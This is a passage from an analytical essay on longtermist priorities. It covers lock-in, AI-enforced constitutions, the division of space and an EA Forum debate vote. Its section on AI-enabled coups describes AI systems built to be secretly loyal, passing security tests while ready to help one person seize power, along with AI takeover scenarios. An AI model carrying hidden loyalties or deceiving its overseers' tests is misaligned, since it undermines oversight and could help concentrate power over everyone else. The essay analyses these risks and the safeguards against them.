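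Threats to survival also have more technical solutions that one organisation can provide alone. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment, and a company can pay for alignment research. But rights for AI systems and rules for settling space need legislation and often international agreement. Many of these questions will also arise late enough for AI systems to do most of the work of answering them.

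Work on the most neglected questions may not mature before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AI safety took many years to develop, and MacAskill and Trammell say that work on the most neglected questions looks better if AGI is at least three years away. Ord's median date of 2038 would leave plenty of time, though he also describes a nine-month scenario that would leave almost none.

It is also hard to tell which projects would improve the future. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* argued that survival could turn out to be bad, whereas flourishing is good by definition. Others replied that projects aimed at flourishing could still turn out badly. Giving digital minds full rights, for example, might protect them from abuse or leave humans powerless, whereas keeping humanity alive is one of the more reliable things anyone can do. MacAskill accepts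 that any particular project to improve the future may be unreliable. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* says that Forethought seems to have a very specific picture of the world after artificial general intelligence, including an intelligence explosion and beneficial AI tools for reasoning. Projects designed for that world could be useless in a different one.

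MacAskill and Trammell reply mainly by pointing to the history of AI safety. A decade ago, they say, the field looked almost hopeless, and a donor could support little beyond the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Since then, researchers have clarified the problem, machine learning has advanced, and the field has grown to include dozens of organisations that can use money and staff. MacAskill and Trammell were very sceptical in the early days, and they expect better futures work to develop similarly.

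The comparison is encouraging but has two weaknesses. AI safety could draw on people's wish to stay alive, a motive that MacAskill and Trammell say most work on *F* lacks. And a field's growth shows that it can employ people and spend money, but not that it has reduced the danger. A movement that tried to change people's values for the sake of distant generations might be a better comparison, but few have existed long enough to judge.

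They also argue that promising problems rarely differ enormously in tractability. Suppose that doubling the resources for an ordinary problem solves 10% of it. Doubling the resources for a problem ten times as tractable would solve it completely, so few important and neglected problems of that kind can remain. Solving 10% of a problem a tenth as tractable would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. Such a problem would be extreme, but the argument doesn't rule out that changing a civilisation's values is one.

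Researchers could prepare to choose a superintelligence's values by working out which values to give current AI systems, just as alignment researchers study today's models in the hope that their methods will work on more powerful ones. Choosing good values might help even if alignment failed, because an AI that took over could create a better future than it otherwise would.

### What "the same ballpark" means

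MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on *F* is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on *S*, which roughly cancels its advantage in neglectedness. That leaves its advantage in scale, which they put at about 100, so by their figures an extra dollar should do about 100 times as much good on *F* as on *S*. Even the least favourable combination of their guesses gives a ratio of 10 (100 × 10 × 1/100). They claim only that the two are in the same ballpark, which is much weaker than their figures imply.

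For the two kinds of work to be equally valuable, *F* would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable than *S*. That is hard to reconcile with their argument that promising problems usually differ by no more than a factor of about 100. The most likely explanation is that they don't trust their estimates enough to rely on the product. MacAskill says that doubts about tractability keep him from being confident that improving the future comes first. His caution seems right, since the estimate of scale can change more than tenfold depending on how failure is defined, and nobody has measured how far money can improve the distant future.

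The series has persuaded some people to go further than that caution might suggest. In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) says the series changed his mind "pretty dramatically" about the best thing to do, and he now works for Forethought.

MacAskill and Trammell recommend a mix of both kinds of work, and expect that personal fit will often determine which one a person should choose. Because the new field still has few jobs or projects to fund, they advise many people who want to join it to build skills or savings first.

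## Avoiding or improving lock-in: MacAskill and Assadi's proposal

People persuaded by MacAskill and Trammell to work on improving the future still have to choose which improvements to attempt. At the end of *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi propose a rule for that choice to replace Maxipok, which is to "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur."

MacAskill and Assadi see their proposal as the latest in a series of steps. Late in the twentieth century, fear of nuclear winter led scientists and philosophers to think about human extinction. Bostrom then widened the subject to every permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and MacAskill and Assadi drop the requirement that the loss be drastic. They want altruists to work on "grand challenges", which are events where people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.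 Their candidates include the rights of digital minds, the division of space, and the institutions in place when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. A treaty with a 1% chance of making the whole future 10% better would just reach the threshold. So would nuclear war, if its existential risk is one in 1,000, as Ord estimated in 2020.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

The proposal builds on MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, in which he judges long-run effects by three qualities. Significance is how much better or worse a state of affairs makes the world while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts once brought about. Contingency is how much it depends on a few specific actions.

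One of the book's examples is the extinction of the glyptodonts, giant relatives of the armadillo that people hunted until about 12,000 years ago. Their absence may last until the end of the universe, so it is extremely persistent. It is less clearly contingent, because a hunter who spared them would have left them for the next hunter, and saving the species would have taken a norm that everybody followed.

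One can multiply the three together, measuring contingency as the share of the time for which the state would not otherwise have existed:

$$\text{long-run value}=\text{significance}\times\text{persistence}\times\text{contingency}$$

Suppose a law against tormenting digital minds adds 2 units of value per century and lasts 1,000 centuries. If another government would have passed the same law ten centuries later, its contingency is 1%, and passing it now adds 2 × 1,000 × 0.01, or 20 units. If nobody else would ever have passed it, the gain is 2,000 units.

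A lock-in is as persistent as anything can be. It is also highly contingent if several outcomes are still open shortly beforehand and a few people will choose between them. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a Forethought essay, MacAskill adds that the effect must be predictable enough to change the expected value of the future. For example, a coin toss that permanently decides between two constitutions is no use to an altruist who can't tell which one is better.

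### Existential impact and trajectory impact

To compare work on lock-in with work against catastrophe, MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action *x* into two parts. They measure it against a baseline, *b*, in which you waste the time or money. *P*<sub>*x*</sub> and *P*<sub>*b*</sub> are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe if you do *x* or *b*. *K*<sub>*x*</sub> and *K*<sub>*b*</sub> are the expected values of the future in each case, given that no catastrophe happens. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the action raises expected value by *P*<sub>*x*</sub>*K*<sub>*x*</sub> − *P*<sub>*b*</sub>*K*<sub>*b*</sub>, which one can rewrite as

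$$\Delta EV_x=(P_x-P_b)K_b+P_x(K_x-K_b)$$

They call the first term the action's existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

The two terms separate the effects of their world government, which would remove a 1% risk of extinction this century but permanently make the future 5% worse. In their story, the danger comes from small terrorist groups with advanced bioweapons. The government would stop them, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity. If the undiminished future is worth 1, then

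$$(1-0.99)\times1+1\times(0.95-1)=0.01-0.05=-0.04$$

Maxipok counts only the gain of 0.01 and recommends the government, although it makes the expected future worse.

A government that removes an extinction risk of *r* but permanently destroys a share *L* of the future's value does good whenever *r* is greater than *L*. If the extinction risk in the example were 6% instead of 1%, Maxipok would have given the right advice. The example limits the danger to one century. If the same 1% risk came back every century, humanity would have about a 94% chance of surviving six centuries without the government, and a guaranteed future with 95% of its potential value would be slightly better.

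The case against the government assumes that the 5% loss is permanent. Suppose it is permanent with probability *q*, and that otherwise people reform the government after a few centuries and the long-run loss is negligible. The expected loss is then 0.05*q* and the gain is 0.01, so the government does net harm only if *q* is above 20%. Someone who thinks no government lasts forever could therefore accept every other number in the example and still support this government.

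### What it takes to lock something in

MacAskill and Assadi's definition of lock-in also covers entering a state that leads to a permanent one. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) uses a broader definition: a feature of society locks in at some time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and only a much smaller set of possibilities has a non-trivial probability afterwards. Suppose aligned superintelligence makes either the United States or China dominant. The winner might keep changing its constitution and never settle on one, but its victory could still make some distant outcomes much more likely than others.

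MacAskill calls this broader class of effects persistent path-dependence, and thinks no sharp line separates it from lock-in. He expects events this century, mostly ones other than extinction and AI takeover, to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value. That would still leave most of the uncertainty. If the standard deviation of the future's value is 30 points today, it would fall to about 24.

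Nothing people have built so far has been permanent, but MacAskill argues that this doesn't rule out lock-in. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still ends up in one slot. Rulers have lost control of the future because they die, can't choose their successors' values, and can't make institutions follow their wishes after they are gone. MacAskill thinks AGI could remove all three limits.

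### An AI system that enforces a constitution

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the case for the best-developed mechanism. As MacAskill retells it, a single dominant power that wanted to preserve a constitution could do so in four steps:

1. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives that system the power to enforce it. For example, it could build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making robots that don't.
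3. It stores copies of the system's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in many places, so that no single attack can destroy them all.
4. As the systems in charge learn and change, it reloads an original copy to check that they still have their original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever Supreme Court justices disagree about what the US Constitution means.

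The mechanism doesn't strictly require a dominant power. A country could use it within its own borders, and the result would last if the country later dominated the world or could always defend itself. Two countries could also bind each other to a treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police systems were aligned with it.

The same technology might preserve rulers as well as rules. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with himself. Rulers could also design citizens who approve of them, which would make secret police unnecessary. Democracies face a milder form of this danger. Max Planck thought that science progresses as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works similarly, parents and companies could end it by designing new minds to share today's morals.

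### Star systems that favour the defender

Division could also become permanent. If holding territory is much easier than conquering it, even weak groups can keep what they have. MacAskill and Assadi think this is plausible for star systems, because an attacker must cross light years and hit precise targets from that distance, while a defender can surround itself with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants to capture.

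The first division of the stars could then last indefinitely, so how they are divided would matter a great deal. If settlers keep what they reach first, whoever is most powerful when settlement begins will own almost everything. In an auction, the richest would win. Owners might later trade or give away star systems, but the final shares would still depend heavily on the original ones.

MacAskill thinks this could happen soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies we can reach. Each craft could carry an AI system and tiny robots to build an industrial base.

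Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers invented ways to overcome them. A division of space would be permanent only if the defenders' advantage survived every later invention. Nobody knows what weapons would be possible with fully developed technology, so this mechanism is much more speculative than the argument about copying software.

### From ten years to forever

A dictator doesn't need any of this technology when he takes power. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably keep control for ten years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In MacAskill and Assadi's version, AGI arrives during the 20-year extension and makes the dictator's rule permanent.

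The doubling length of the stages matters a great deal. Suppose the first stage lasts ten years, each later stage is twice as long as the one before, and the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each. They have only a 12% chance of getting through 20 stages, but those stages add up to more than ten million years. If every stage lasted ten years, they would have the same 12% chance of lasting just 200 years. If the leaders learn from experience, so that their chance of losing power halves with each stage (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), they have about an 81% chance of never losing it. The argument therefore depends on whether holding power for a while makes it easier to hold power for longer.

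The historical evidence for lock-in is mixed. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But Stalin's regime killed around a million people in two years and still ended. MacAskill replies that past rulers certainly wanted to stay in power but lacked the means. He adds that longer lifespans would strengthen the desire, since a ruler who can live for ten thousand years has a selfish reason to plan that far ahead.

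Lock-in also depends on when AGI arrives. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three. If he is right, a regime that survives just ten years may last long enough to be locked in. The same reasoning applies to good institutions. He thinks the framers of the United States Constitution may already have shaped the very long run, if their country reaches superintelligence first and builds AI-enforced institutions on liberal principles.

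### Errors, rivals and shocks

All these mechanisms assume that the locked-in system can correct its own errors, keep out rivals and survive surprises.

Digital storage makes random errors easy to handle. Suppose a regime keeps five copies of its AI system, and each independently has a 1% chance of being corrupted before the next check. The chance that at least three are corrupted, and so outvote the rest, is about one in 100,000. But copying doesn't protect against a flaw in the original. If the system learned a slightly wrong version of the constitution, every copy will enforce that version.

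Learning causes a subtler problem, because an AI system that keeps gathering evidence will change its beliefs about how to achieve its goals and may also change what it means by the words in them. Suppose a constitution protects "citizens" and somebody later invents minds that can merge and divide. The original copy of the system has never encountered such minds, so it has to learn about them before it can judge whether the current system applies the word correctly, and by then it is no longer quite the original. Some sceptics expect that over a long enough time, even a population of AI systems with fixed goals would drift a long way. Others point out that rational agents sometimes have good reasons to act at random, which might occasionally end the lock-in.

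The power to redesign minds could also weaken a lock-in. A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* thinks that self-modification and the design of new beings lead to instability. MacAskill expects some people to use these tools to make their convictions unshakeable. A zealot, for instance, might remove his own ability to doubt. Both effects seem likely, but people who fix their beliefs will keep them while others go on changing theirs. Over time, this should favour fixed beliefs, unless the people who hold them do worse as circumstances change.

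A regime with rivals may have to change to compete, so MacAskill's argument requires either one dominant power or a lasting advantage for defenders. Even then, neighbours may be able to change the regime by persuasion, since sending a better argument or a more seductive religion by radio takes far fewer resources than sending an army. The regime could shut out such messages, but it would then have to cut itself off from trade as well.

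MacAskill expects advanced AI to predict shocks such as floods and epidemics, and to help leaders avoid mistakes. He also expects new inventions to stop upsetting the balance of power once a civilisation has made nearly every possible discovery. This argument is strongest for the distant future and weakest for the years just after AGI arrives, when he expects inventions to come faster than ever. A regime would have to survive those years of disruption to reach the later period of stability.

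These objections make it harder to believe that any particular constitution will last for a billion years. They count less against the weaker claim that decisions this century will shift the odds between very different futures, which is all MacAskill needs. He and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

### If everything short of extinction washes out

Some longtermists think the effects of dictatorships, world wars and changes in values eventually fade. On this view, which MacAskill and Assadi call persistence scepticism, only the end of civilisation has a lasting effect.

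Someone who thinks we can't predict which civilisations will be better has a reason to prevent extinction but not to align AI. An AI that took over would probably go on building a civilisation of its own, and they have no reason to prefer ours to the AI's.

Even preventing extinction would matter less than it seems to, since another species on Earth or aliens might replace us. Suppose each has an even chance of doing so, in line with MacAskill's rough estimates, and the two chances are independent. Somebody then replaces us 75% of the time. A sceptic who expects every civilisation to be equally good would then assign these values:

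| What happens | Expected value | Gain from making it one percentage point less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay in control | 100 | – |
| A permanent human dictatorship | 100 | 0 |
| AI takes over and builds a civilisation | 100 | 0 |
| Humans go extinct | 75 | 0.25 |

A sceptic who wants to treat alignment as a priority again has to judge that an AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that judgement while refusing to judge whether the world would go better under American or Chinese dominance. Human societies may resemble each other far more than any of them resembles an AI's, but he argues that human-directed futures could also vary dramatically in value. This is a good challenge to anyone who works on alignment for the sake of the far future and dismisses work on values as hopeless. It doesn't apply to people who work on alignment to protect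 those alive today, or who expect a misaligned AI to build nothing that lasts.

A more thorough form of scepticism holds that even the effects of extinction are unpredictable. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can justifiably believe that anything we can do now will have more than a negligible good influence a billion years from now. He invents a deliberately outrageous case for nuclear war. Suppose a war has a 5% chance of killing everyone but frightens the survivors into reducing existential risk from 2% to 1.9% per century. The chance that humanity survives the next 10,000 years would rise from 13.3% to 14.0%. He thinks such stories are as easy to make up as the usual longtermist ones, and that we have no good way to choose between them.

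The lock-in mechanisms are a partial answer. If an AI system can preserve a constitution, we can predict that the constitution will still be in force in a billion years without tracing all the causes and effects in between. But we would still have to judge which constitution is better for beings we can hardly imagine. Schwitzgebel supports many longtermist projects anyway because of their likely benefits over the next several hundred years, when the difference between a free society and a tyranny is much easier to judge.

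### Delaying a lock-in or improving it

Under MacAskill and Assadi's rule, people can either postpone irreversible decisions or try to make them well. Governments could delay these decisions by limiting the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, or by temporarily banning anyone from claiming or settling other star systems. They could improve the outcome by preventing any one country or company from controlling AGI, encouraging moral debate before the decisions are made, and putting humble people in charge of designing permanent institutions. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, adds that it may sometimes be better to make a decision sooner.

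Delay makes sense when people don't know what they want or expect to choose better later. But it has to last long enough for them to work out what they want or become better at choosing, and a country that stops alone may let a less careful one decide. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* objects that we don't know whether to slow AI down or to press on and solve alignment before worse people build something dangerous. His objection is aimed at Maxipok, but it applies equally to the rule that replaces it.

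An example shows when locking in something good is better than staying open. Suppose we could permanently adopt a decent constitution today that would produce a future worth 60. If we wait, there is a 50% chance of a future worth 90, a 30% chance of one worth 40, and a 20% chance that a tyrant takes over and leaves nothing of value. Waiting is worth

$$0.5\times90+0.3\times40+0.2\times0=57$$

so we should adopt the constitution. If better safeguards halve the chance of tyranny and raise the chance of the best outcome to 60%, waiting is worth 66, and we should stay open. A permanent rule that only prevented tyranny would do better still. If the other two outcomes kept their relative odds, the expected value would be about 71.

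Such a rule locks in very little, and people with different values could all have reason to accept it. But it would be hard to keep the rule this limited. MacAskill warns that if the whole world agreed on a few minimal moral norms, those norms could lead to a much more thorough lock-in. Would-be tyrants would also be tempted to take over any body strong enough to stop them all forever.

He also describes why people who have power find it hard to leave the future open. A liberal may think it reckless to risk a fascist takeover in some later century, a fascist may think the same about a return to democracy, and each can use the calculation above to justify locking in their own values. The calculation is safest to follow when people who disagree about what a good future is would also accept its result, which is much more likely for a ban on tyranny than for a complete constitution.

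### When alignment gives one person control

The first step in *AGI and Lock-in*'s recipe is to align an AI system with the constitution. Alignment research, which protects humanity from misaligned AI, therefore also gives a would-be dictator a tool he needs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI that surpasses human experts to seize power, even in an established democracy.

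Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to obey. AI systems loyal to one person could replace them all. After a coup, a general strike would achieve nothing, and the leader could discard the allies who had helped him.

The loyalty might also be secret. The head of an AI company could replace senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction, and tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until some of them were running military robots. The robots would pass their security tests but obey him when he tried to seize power. He wouldn't need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces didn't intervene.

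A few executives or officials might keep the best AI systems for themselves. One person with millions of superhuman AI strategists, weapons designers and hackers could find a path to power that nobody else would notice in time to stop them.

Forethought says the danger exists whether or not alignment succeeds. A plotter who wrongly believes that his AI systems are aligned may seize power with their help and then lose it to them. Some critics go further and argue that human coups make AI takeover more likely, because the plotter has to give AI systems the means to seize a country and can't easily use other people to control them while they do it.

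Suppose that a future under broadly shared human control is worth 40, one under a permanent dictator is worth 5, and one after an AI takeover is worth 0. An advance in alignment cuts the chance of takeover from 10% to 5%, which adds 2 to the expected value if nothing else changes. But leaders who trust their AI systems more will also give them more power. If this raises the chance of permanent dictatorship from 5% to 8%, it lowers the expected value by 0.03 × 35, or 1.05, which is more than half the benefit. These figures are invented, and no one has measured how far better alignment would raise the risk of a coup. In this example, the advance still adds 0.95, but it would add slightly more than twice as much with safeguards that stopped the risk of dictatorship from rising.

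The value of 5 may be too high. MacAskill notes that people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. He thinks such a ruler might torture enemies for entertainment. For someone who shares Gloor's concern with the worst outcomes, a small chance of such torture could outweigh everything else.

Safety measures can cause the same conflict. A single national AI project would have no domestic competitors to race against, so it could be more careful. But it would give a few people control of the most powerful systems. On the figures above, removing a percentage point of takeover risk would gain 0.4 and adding a percentage point of dictatorship risk would lose 0.35, so a project that did both in equal measure would achieve almost nothing. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they must do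 so to reduce other risks, and to protect any central project against coups.

It also recommends giving several independent groups access to the most capable systems. This makes a monopoly less likely but may make attacks easier. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in 2026, some observers argued that other companies would soon match its hacking abilities, and that small groups could then disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment. Developers could limit access to groups such as courts, legislatures and rival companies, but they would have to prevent anyone else from gaining it.

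Some precautions serve both aims. An audit that looks for secret loyalties may also find goals that nobody intended, because both can produce a system that behaves well only until it has a chance to do otherwise. Forethought also recommends buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup. Powerful people have a selfish reason to agree to such rules, since most of them would lose if someone else seized control. A person who expects to win no longer has that reason, so Forethought wants the rules in place before AI systems can meaningfully help with a coup.

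## How Effective Altruism Forum users voted in March 2025

The rankings so far come from essays and papers that defend them. In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, asked its users to vote on a similar question. Many voters explained their choices, and their comments show which premises divide people who have read many of the same arguments, though the vote can't show which ranking is right.

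### The statement and the scale

Existential Choices Debate Week ran from 17 to 23 March. In *Announcing*, Toby Tremlett (2025) asked users whether they agreed that marginal work is better spent on "reducing the chance of our extinction" than on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Users answered by placing their avatars on a sliding scale from "strong disagree" to "strong agree", and could attach a comment.

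Three footnotes defined the terms. "On the margin" meant where the next talented person or funder would do the most good, with no preference between the two. "Our" referred to all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including digital minds. Raising the value of the future counted only if it came from something other than reducing extinction risk. Without that last rule, someone who thought preventing extinction was the best way to improve the future might have voted in the middle.

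Preventing a permanent dictatorship therefore belonged on the "value" side of the scale, as did most work on s-risks and the moral circle.

On the first day, Tremlett (2025) hosted *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a two-hour written discussion that any user could join. The other guests were the grantmaker Tyler John, the independent researcher Michael St Jules, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, and Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI. Users also wrote posts for the week, including John's *Power Laws of Value* and Buhler's essay on optimistic longtermism, both listed on the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) page.

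### The votes

The Forum's closing page, *Best of*, introduces the final vote but doesn't give the number of voters or the distribution in words, and there seems to be no written tally elsewhere. The discussion thread gives a partial picture, because the site displayed many commenters' positions as a percentage of the distance from the middle of the scale to one end. These are the 84 positions displayed there:

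| Position on the statement | Commenters |
|---|---|
| Disagree, at least halfway to the end | 28 |
| Disagree, less than halfway | 26 |
| Exactly in the middle | 1 |
| Agree, less than halfway | 12 |
| Agree, at least halfway | 17 |

About two thirds of these commenters preferred improving the future to preventing extinction, but nearly half of the 84 were closer to the middle than to either end. Eleven had changed position. Cameron Holmes reduced his disagreement from 71% to 50% during an exchange with Colbourn about whether humans who lose power to AI would eventually die out. John Salter, who expects the far future to be bad on average, moved the other way and ended at 71% disagreement.

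People who comment may differ from those who vote silently, so these figures are a poor guide to the full result. They are an even worse guide to what consequentialists think, because most consequentialists have probably never used the Forum and voters didn't have to be consequentialists. Colbourn also complained that a vote is hard to interpret without knowing how likely the voter thinks extinction is. He guessed that many people who disagreed would switch if they shared his belief that extinction is more than 50% likely within five years.

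### Doubts about what anyone can change

In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) collected the voters' reasons. Many who agreed with the statement doubted that anyone knows how to improve the distant future. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who voted 50% agree, thought that making good futures better was probably more important but much less tractable.

Tremlett was also unconvinced that such work is tractable. He would probably dislike many visions of the future that would have seemed fine to him a century ago, so he felt morally uncomfortable about doing more than ensuring that there is a future, a goal that most moral views recommend.

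Kenneth Diao replied that Tremlett's worry is self-defeating, because it suggests that the future will be bad and so not worth saving. That goes too far, since someone can distrust today's visions and still expect later generations to have better ones, as Ord does. But the worry does require some confidence in those later generations.

Another user, Maxime Riché, asked why choosing the values of a superintelligent AI wouldn't be a tractable way to improve the future. Tremlett answered that researchers don't understand current models well enough, and that what a model writes may not reflect its goals. He also said he didn't know of any uncontroversial values to give such a system, other than those that would already be part of efforts to control it.

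Tractability depends partly on whether a change lasts. At the symposium, Mogensen worried that better values and institutions would fade without a lock-in. MacAskill replied that he thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much and said this might depend on what counts as lock-in.

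### Neglected, or merely contested

Derek Shiller voted 93% disagree, arguing that nearly everyone has a reason to worry about extinction, while few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Another voter objected that environmentalists, libertarians and the left are trying to steer humanity in a better direction. Shiller replied that these groups mostly plan for a world that works as it has for the past 50 years, and that far fewer people are planning for one where artificial general intelligence is commonplace.

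A cause can also be neglected because one group's success would come at another's expense. Ozzie Gooen, who leaned towards agreeing with the statement, observed that if utilitarians secure another 5% of the universe for their aims, everybody else gets 5% less. At the symposium, John suggested that trajectory changes are long-term power grabs by people with particular values, a view he called cynical and oversimplified. On his account, they are neglected because most people who seek power want it now. This neglect makes the distant future easier to influence, but opposition could grow quickly once other groups notice what is at stake.

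### Who counts, and whether survival is good

St Jules favoured improving the future because he doesn't think it valuable to bring future beings into existence for their own sake. On his view, preventing extinction mainly benefits the billions of people who would otherwise die. But if civilisation survives, an astronomical number of beings may have lives that people today could make better or worse. If there are 10<sup>16</sup> of them, improving each life by a millionth of what a life is worth would do as much good as saving ten billion lives.

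St Jules's conclusion follows from only some person-affecting views. Policies that change the distant future also change who is born, so on a strict version hardly anyone in that future is better off than they would otherwise have been. His reasoning requires a version on which better lives are preferable to worse ones even when different people would live them.

In another exchange, a voter called Tax Geek said it made no moral difference whether humanity died out in 500 years or 600. David Mathers asked why, if it is wrong to create someone who will live in agony, it isn't good to create someone who will be happy. Tax Geek answered that creating a person and making that person happy are separate acts, and only the second is good. For example, a parent who abandons a child deserves no credit if kind strangers give the child a happy life. The example shows that the parent deserves no praise,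 but it shows less clearly that the child's happy life adds nothing to the world, which is what a consequentialist needs to know.

Zach Groff voted 36% disagree because he thought the value of survival was positive, but not robustly so. He was optimistic mainly for a theoretical reason, which was that a civilisation that can spread through space could probably spread happiness with little extra effort. But he found the historical record ambiguous. Improving the future seemed more reliably good to him, provided it was tractable, and he suspected it wasn't much less tractable than preventing extinction.

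Much of this uncertainty concerns digital minds. The voter JackM shared Anthis's fear that people would use them as they now use farmed animals. Dylan Richardson replied that hens and slaves suffer partly because they are badly suited to what their owners want, whereas engineers could design a digital worker that enjoys being useful. JackM questioned whether happiness would make a machine more productive, since computing power, algorithms and data do so whether or not it is happy. Richardson granted that people might create conscious minds by accident and never know. If so, nobody would be trying to make those minds happy, which weakens his comparison.

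When Mathers voted, he also wrote that he had no idea which side was right. Anthony DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer from an impartial altruistic perspective. The scale had no separate option for that answer, so a voter who thinks the two kinds of work are equally good and one who thinks nobody can compare them would both end up near the middle, if the second voted at all.

### What "our extinction" meant

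The definition of "our" affected the vote at least as much as these disagreements. If AI systems killed every human and then built their own civilisation, this would not be extinction under the footnote's definition, because intelligent life from Earth would have survived.

Owen Cotton-Barratt followed the footnote. He thought that most AI catastrophes wouldn't kill everyone, and that many of those that did would leave AI systems able to act in the universe. He therefore counted nearly all work on AI risk as raising the value of futures in which "we" survive. He thought that work deserved the most attention, and voted 86% disagree. William Kiely ignored the footnote because he thought it completely changed the statement's ordinary meaning. He counted a takeover that killed all humans as extinction, and agreed fairly strongly with the statement. Despite their opposite votes, both could have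 chosen to give their next dollar to the same alignment project.

Ryan Greenblatt had raised the problem before the vote. In the comments on Tremlett's announcement, he estimated a perhaps one-in-three chance that a misaligned AI takeover would kill basically all humans within a century. He thought preventing takeover was a good use of extra people, so his vote depended on how to classify the other two thirds of cases. Tremlett then added a note to the announcement, explaining that it would not count as extinction if conscious AI systems had killed all the humans but were living good lives. Tremlett added that someone who thought this outcome bad and likely might have a reason to disagree with the statement.

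After Kiely's comment, Tremlett considered a further change, which would count a takeover by AI without consciousness or moral value as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that this would build a moral judgement into the question, so people who disagree about which minds matter would also disagree about whether extinction had happened. It was also unclear how to classify an AI civilisation in which only a small component had any value.

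The definition also led to very different estimates of the risk. At Tremlett's symposium, Fin Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century far below 1%, because he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI survivors. MacAskill suggested 1–5% for passing a point of no return, for example if humans and most other mammals died and no other species ever developed advanced technology. Mogensen thought an engineered pandemic might be the main danger, since human culture may be an evolutionary accident that wouldn't happen twice. Colbourn put the risk at about 90% without a well-enforced moratorium. He thought AI successors probably wouldn't count as life or matter morally, so a misaligned superintelligence that destroyed the biosphere would cause extinction even if the AI kept running.

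### MacAskill's four activities

MacAskill expected the word "extinction" to confuse voters. In a short post that appears on the EA Forum's page for the week, he separates human extinction from the end of all intelligent life that originates on Earth. He warns that someone could think nothing matters more than stopping a superintelligence from killing every human and still have to vote "disagree". He proposes asking which of four activities deserves priority. Cotton-Barratt suggested using them to redraw the two sides of the debate:

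| Activity | What it aims to do | Side under the footnotes | Side under Cotton-Barratt's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future at all | Ensure that some intelligent life from Earth has a future | Agree | Agree |
| More human futures | Make it likelier that humans stay in control | Disagree | Agree |
| Better human futures | Improve the futures that humans control | Disagree | Disagree |
| Better AI futures | Improve the futures that AI controls | Disagree | Disagree |

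Most alignment work belongs in the second row. Suppose that 10 of 100 voters give priority to having a future at all, 40 to more human futures, and 50 to one of the other two. Under the footnotes, the statement loses by 90 votes to 10. Under Cotton-Barratt's proposal, the 40 votes count for the statement instead, so the same priorities produce a tie.

The typology also separates people whom the original question grouped together. For example, someone who wants to prevent an AI takeover and someone who wants any AI that takes over to have decent values would both vote "disagree", but they might fund completely different research.

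Many real projects still fall into several rows. Dan Keys compared AI takeover to a serious car crash, which is worth avoiding both because it might kill you and because it might ruin your life if you survive. Tremlett advised voting according to where most of a project's value comes from. One critic, posting as jackva, thought the question had little practical use because few projects predictably serve only one side. He also worried that publicly weighing extinction against other losses would put off potential allies. His first point is a good reason not to treat the vote as a guide to funding. But some choices separate the aims, such as the choice between stockpiling protective equipment and researching the legal rights of digital minds.

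### Later evidence

No later survey seems to have repeated the question. The closest is a Forum debate planned for 23 to 29 March 2026. In *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, Tremlett (2026) proposed debating the claim that a world where AI goes well for humans will, by default, also go well for other sentient beings. This matters to the choice between alignment and moral circle expansion because people who agree with the claim have less reason to fund separate work on animals and digital minds. That vote also seems to have no written tally.

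*Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* reports a shift in longtermists' focus from AI takeover towards the danger that a few people will seize extreme power. One reason its author heard in conversation was that alignment now looks more promising than some had expected. Many longtermists consider misaligned AI by far the most likely cause of human extinction, so good news about alignment makes extinction seem less likely. People who seize power, by contrast, usually have some use for other people and would probably leave them alive. These informal conversations can suggest why some longtermists changed their priorities, but not how many did.

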